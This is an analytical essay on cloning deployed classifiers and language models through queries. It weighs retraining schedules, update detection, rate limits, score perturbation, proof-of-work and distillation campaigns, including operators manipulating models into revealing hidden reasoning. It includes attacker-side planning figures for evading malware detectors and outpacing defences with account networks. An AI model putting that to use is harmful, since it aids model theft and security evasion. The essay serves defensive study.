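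Suppose a copier can send 200 queries a day to a classifier that its owner retrains weekly. A clone that needs 4,000 queries takes 20 days. If the copier starts right after an update, the answers come from three versions of the target, and if it starts at any other time, they usually come from four. A clone that needs only 450 queries takes just over two days, so a copier that starts right after an update finishes almost five days before the next one. On the MixMatch curve for CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries give about 94% agreement with the target and 450 give about 90%, so the last four points take nearly 18 more days.

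The table shows how much of each interval the copier spends with a finished clone of the current version, again at 200 queries a day.

| Retraining interval | Queries per interval | With a 450-query clone | With a 4,000-query clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | never | never |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 67.9% | never |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| 90 days | 18,000 | 97.5% | 77.8% |

A less accurate clone is therefore the better choice for the copier when the owner retrains often. The copier can also use a rough clone while still collecting answers to improve it. With weekly retraining, these extra answers raise the clone's agreement with the target from 90% on the third day to about 92% on the seventh, when the owner replaces the target.

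These figures exclude testing, which can take longer than building. Measuring 90% agreement to within two percentage points takes about 900 queries, or four and a half days at this rate, which is almost all the time the looser clone has left. A copier in a hurry must settle for a rough test or trust the clone without one.

### When a closer clone is still worth building

A looser clone is ready sooner, but someone who needs 93% agreement can't use one that reaches only 90%. At 200 queries a day, weekly retraining may make 93% unattainable.

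The effect of retraining also shrinks when updates change few labels, because most answers from earlier versions are still right. Of the 4,000 answers in the example, 1,400 are two updates old by the end and another 1,400 are one update old. If each update changes 4% of the labels, at most 168 answers (4.2%) are out of date. If each changes 0.6%, as in Amazon's sentiment service between 2021 and 2022, at most 25 are. A copier facing such small updates can ignore the schedule and keep collecting. With updates as large as Amazon's the year before, up to 706 answers could be out of date, and the clone would be trained on a mix of answers from three different models.

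The daily limit also affects how long the queries take. Rigaki and Garcia ran antivirus products on their own machines, where no vendor could count the queries. There, 4,000 queries take only as long as the scanning, so there is little reason to settle for 450.

For evasion, a less accurate clone may be the better choice even if the owner never retrains the model. Clones with 79% and 97% agreement were about equally useful against antivirus products, so the extra queries would have helped very little.

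### Refreshing an old clone

A copier can refresh the old clone after each update instead of starting again. This means keeping the clone and its training data, checking whether the target has changed, and querying the target again on only some of the inputs.

To check for an update, the copier sends old inputs again and compares the answers. If the version agreement is v, the chance that m randomly chosen inputs all keep their labels is v^m, so the copier needs about 3/(1 − v) queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. The next table applies this to three updates of commercial services that Liang and colleagues measured, for a copier with 4,000 stored answers.

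| Version agreement | Queries for a 95% chance of noticing | Stored answers now out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% (Amazon, 2021–2022) | 507 | 24 |
| 96.1% (Microsoft, FER+) | 75 | 157 |
| 83.2% (Amazon, 2020–2021) | 17 | 672 |

Large updates to the target are easy to notice. Small ones are hard to notice, but missing one does little harm. A single changed answer doesn't prove that the target was updated, since some targets' verdicts change from day to day without an update.

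Scores make the check much cheaper, because retraining usually shifts nearly every score a little. The best measurements come from language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requests one token and its probability. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint (one model at one provider), compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) puts the cost of hourly checks with a different method at $0.52 a year. That method detected that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model, a change also recorded in the provider's public log.

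Relabelling uses the most queries, because the copier doesn't know which stored answers are wrong. Suppose an update changed 4% of them and the copier wants no more than 1% to be out of date. If it chooses inputs at random, it has to ask again about three quarters of the collection, or 3,000 queries, which saves little. If the update changed 1% or less, no relabelling is needed. This is the main reason refreshing a clone takes few queries when version agreement is high.

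The other reason is that small updates may mostly affect inputs near the decision boundary, which the old clone can help to find. If all the changes fall on the tenth of inputs closest to the boundary, a copier can correct them all with 400 queries in two days. But retraining to catch a new malware family may change labels far from the old boundary, where the clone gives wrong labels with high confidence. A careful copier would therefore also need to query a random sample and some entirely new inputs.

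In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) developed a method for customers that shows how much a well-chosen sample can save. They tested commercial services on 36 combinations of service and dataset, and in 12 of them accuracy changed by more than one percentage point between spring 2020 and spring 2021. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but the accuracy of Google's speech recognition changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits.

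Their method estimates changes in the service's confusion matrix, a table of how often inputs of each true class receive each label. It groups inputs by true class and difficulty, then sends more queries from the groups where the answers vary most. If a service always recognises dogs but guesses at cats, a few dog pictures are enough and most of the queries should use cat pictures. The method needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling to reach the same error.

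A copier couldn't rely on the confusion matrix alone to detect changed labels. If the label for one dog picture changes from right to wrong and the label for another changes from wrong to right, the matrix stays the same. Comparing stored answers one by one would reveal both changes.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many queries a copier saves by refreshing a clone after the target is updated, instead of building a new one. The nearest evidence comes from owners who update their own detectors with few labels. Li and colleagues updated a Windows malware detector each month with a fixed collection of older files and 500 new ones. With fewer than 500, the detector became unusable at low false-positive rates. They also report, citing earlier work, that neither fine-tuning an old model nor retraining from scratch was effective when new labels were scarce, which is why they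 used a special training method. A copier might do better, because the target's answers are easier to get than true labels.

### Retraining on a schedule or after drift

Owners can retrain at fixed intervals or wait until their data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compares both with never retraining. The study used 23,190 Android malware samples from five families, sorted by date and divided into batches of 50. In each test, a classifier had to tell one family from another as new batches arrived.

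The most successful drift detector learns which region of the data contains most of a batch, then counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside it. The owner retrains when the ratio of samples outside the region to samples inside it changes by more than a set amount. This method doesn't require the true labels. The table gives average results for a small neural network.

| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
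|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |
| When the region test finds drift | 94.9% | about 65% |
| When a clustering test finds drift | 94.8% | about 58% |
| When a statistical test finds drift | 93.8% | about 69% |

Triggered retraining kept most of the benefit with about a third of the updates. Results in practice would probably be worse, because the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data and describe the resulting performance as an upper bound. They also chose the drift detectors' settings after seeing which gave the best results. Telling two malware families apart is also a different task from telling malware from harmless files.

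Cutting updates by 65% on a weekly schedule would give a copier more time by lengthening the average interval from 7 days to 20, just long enough to collect 4,000 answers at 200 a day. But the owner would probably skip the updates that change the model least, so clones may gain less than the longer interval suggests. Updates would also come at irregular times, although a copier who follows the same malware could guess when one is due.

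Retraining a model only when a detector signals drift can be worse than retraining on a fixed schedule if the detector is bad. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured the energy used to maintain three models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. With the best detector for each model, retraining on detected drift used around 7%, 10% and 40% less energy than a fixed schedule. But one detector found no drift in data where retraining clearly helped, so the model was as inaccurate as one that was never retrained. Two others signalled drift so often that retraining used more energy than it did on the fixed schedule.

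### What an update costs the owner

For small models, computing is the smallest cost of retraining. The most demanding of Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' three models would use an estimated 11.1 million joules a year if retrained daily. That is about 3 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar at typical US prices. This estimate assumes retraining on only the newest data, which took up to 25% less energy than retraining on all the data and hardly affected accuracy. Li and colleagues' monthly update took about 14 minutes on one graphics card.

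Labelling takes far more work. Li and colleagues call it the main obstacle to regular retraining, because someone has to take the malware apart by hand or run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each of their 500 monthly files, labelling would take 125 hours a month. Analysts also have little chance of reusing old knowledge, because between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month of Li and colleagues' 2024 data had not appeared the month before.

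Every update also introduces new errors. In the Android experiments of Ghiani and colleagues, for example, updated models missed malware that earlier versions had detected. An owner who updates more often has to check for these errors more often.

An owner could make clones outdated without labelling new data by retraining on the same data with a new random seed, which more than halved the success of attacks on Magika. But a new seed doesn't help the model detect new malware, and it still makes the model mislabel some samples it used to label correctly. Adding the attacker's samples to the training data can protect better against old attacks, as the MalGAN experiments showed.

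Li and colleagues tested whether an owner can add that kind of protection every month. They attacked five monthly versions of their detector with a method that uses the detector's scores to guide changes to a program without changing what it does. They then repeated the updates with altered malware in the training data.

| Altered malware in the training data | Attack success | Ordinary malware detected | Training time per month |
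|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 70.3% | 14 minutes |
| This month's malware only | 5.1% | 70.0% | 46 minutes |
| This month's and older malware | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 hours |

Altering only the newest malware more than halved the attack's success and barely reduced detection. Altering the older malware as well took 77 times as long as an ordinary update and ruined the detector.

An attacker who had full access to the detector and changed its numeric inputs always succeeded against both versions. Training against small changes of this kind reduced their success rate to 3.2%, but larger changes still worked 76% of the time, and the program-altering attack did as well as before. The full-access attack doesn't produce working programs, so it is a worst case. Still, an owner who adds attack samples to each update needs to know which attacks to expect.

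### Rate limits

The number of answers a copier can collect from one version of the model is the daily limit per account times the number of accounts times the retraining interval in days. Halving the limit reduces this total as much as retraining twice as often, and it requires no new labels. However, only an update can make existing clones outdated.

A limit of 50 queries a day works well against an attacker with one account, because even the 450-query clone then takes nine days. To stop an attacker with 20 accounts from finishing within a week, the owner would have to allow each account only three queries a day, and few customers would accept that.

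Anthropic found a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that were banned. If each account sent 200 queries a day, 20,000 accounts could send 4 million a day, or 4,000 in about a minute and a half. The effectiveness of a daily limit therefore depends on how hard it is to open an account.

### Coarser answers

Hiding or distorting scores is meant to raise the number of queries needed to clone a model. For the two-class models of Tramèr and colleagues, hiding the scores raised that number from 41 to 827. At 200 queries a day, cloning takes about four days instead of five hours, which is a real delay but still less than a week.

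With millions of queries, coarser answers may hardly matter. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared defences against copiers who have no real data and make up their own inputs. The table shows the accuracy of clones of a CIFAR-10 classifier under two attacks. One used the target's scores and 20 million queries, and the other used only hard labels and 8 million queries.

| Defence | Clone trained on scores | Clone trained on hard labels |
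|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| Random changes to the scores | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Changes designed to mislead the clone's training | 78.1% | 84.1% |
| *MISLEADER* | 40.7% | 71.0% |

Changing the scores made almost no difference to the copier who used only labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar task with 100 classes, the label-only attack produced a 72.6% accurate clone from 10 million queries, while the attack that used scores reached 58.7% with 200 million. The two attacks use different methods, so this doesn't mean that labels carry more information than scores.

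The defence in the last row replaces the target with three models of different designs and returns their average answer. Cheng and colleagues train each one to match the target on ordinary inputs while making it hard for a simulated clone to imitate. This defence had the largest effect in the table, and the defended classifier was slightly more accurate than the original. A copier with hard labels could still build a clone that was right 71% of the time. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the target's mistakes the clones repeated.

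None of these attacks would get far under a daily limit. At 200 queries a day, 8 million take about 110 years.

### Proof-of-work

A service can also slow copiers down with proof-of-work, which requires the user's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested a version in which the computer looks for a string of characters that makes a scrambled output begin with a certain number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average work, but the service can check the solution in one step.

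The service makes the puzzles harder for users whose queries seem to reveal more than a normal customer's. To estimate how much a query reveals, the researchers trained up to 250 models on separate parts of the target's training data and counted an answer as revealing when the models disagreed about the input. The table shows the effect on copying a classifier of handwritten digits.

| Copier's inputs | Queries | Agreement | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
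|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with MixMatch | 8,000 | 99.6% | 59 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 99.0% | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours |
| Synthetic | 2 million | 95.7% | 4 hours | 77 hours |

The copier with the right kind of data built the best clone with almost no delay. On CIFAR-10, the same method took 24% longer with puzzles. This weakness is serious for security classifiers because anyone can collect real emails or malware samples, and queries built from them would look much like a customer's.

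Even the copier using unrelated photographs finished in under six hours, which is no obstacle to copying a model that is retrained weekly. A limit of 200 queries a day would have stretched the same 10,000 queries to 50 days. Unlike a daily limit, puzzles don't stop a customer who suddenly needs many answers. They could also work against copiers with many accounts if the service set the difficulty for each query separately, but Dziedzic and colleagues left that for future work.

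### Copying language models

Companies that copy language models also need queries, but retraining affects them much less. They want a model that can write programs or solve problems, and a correct solution stays correct when the laboratory releases a new version. Mixing answers from several versions is harmless or even useful, because the later answers are often better. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of collecting answers from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and trying to take the best abilities of each. Such a mixture would be useless to someone who wanted to reproduce one model's mistakes.

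The laboratories' reports show how large these campaigns are. Anthropic gave figures for three companies in February 2026. In September, it attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. The last column is based on the earlier example of 20,000 accounts each sending 200 queries a day.

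| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Time at 4 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1 hour |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 20 hours |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 3 days |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 38 days |

The table shows that a large network of accounts could finish most of the campaigns before the next model came out, though the real campaigns may have been much slower. The counts of exchanges aren't comparable with the number of labels needed to copy a classifier, because one exchange can contain thousands of words.

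New releases still matter to these copiers because they want the strongest model available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This resembles refreshing a clone after the target is retrained, except that the answers MiniMax had already collected weren't out of date. Alibaba's campaign also covered two successive versions, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

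Models under a fixed name change less often than the pace of releases suggests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, which were checked hourly for more than four months. About 85% of the endpoints showed no suspected changes. A copier who needed a consistent target could often have one for months.

An old copy can be worth having as long as it is better than what its maker could build alone. The US agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, and a company keeps both benefits after the original model is gone. The copy loses value as competitors improve. It is also a poor guide to the weaknesses of the laboratory's current model, so someone looking for those weaknesses is in the same position as someone copying a spam filter.

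Defences that reduce what copiers collect per day may therefore achieve more than frequent releases. Many copiers now want the reasoning behind a model's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such operation, which had begun by early July 2026. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden, and didn't break into any database.

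According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the 90 to 99% reduction that Anthropic reports for its new safeguards also applies to reasoning. If the reduction lasts, a collection that used to take a month would take between ten months and eight years. By then, the laboratory would have replaced the model several times, and even a copier who only wants capability would be collecting answers from a model no longer worth copying. However, Anthropic can count only the copying it detects.
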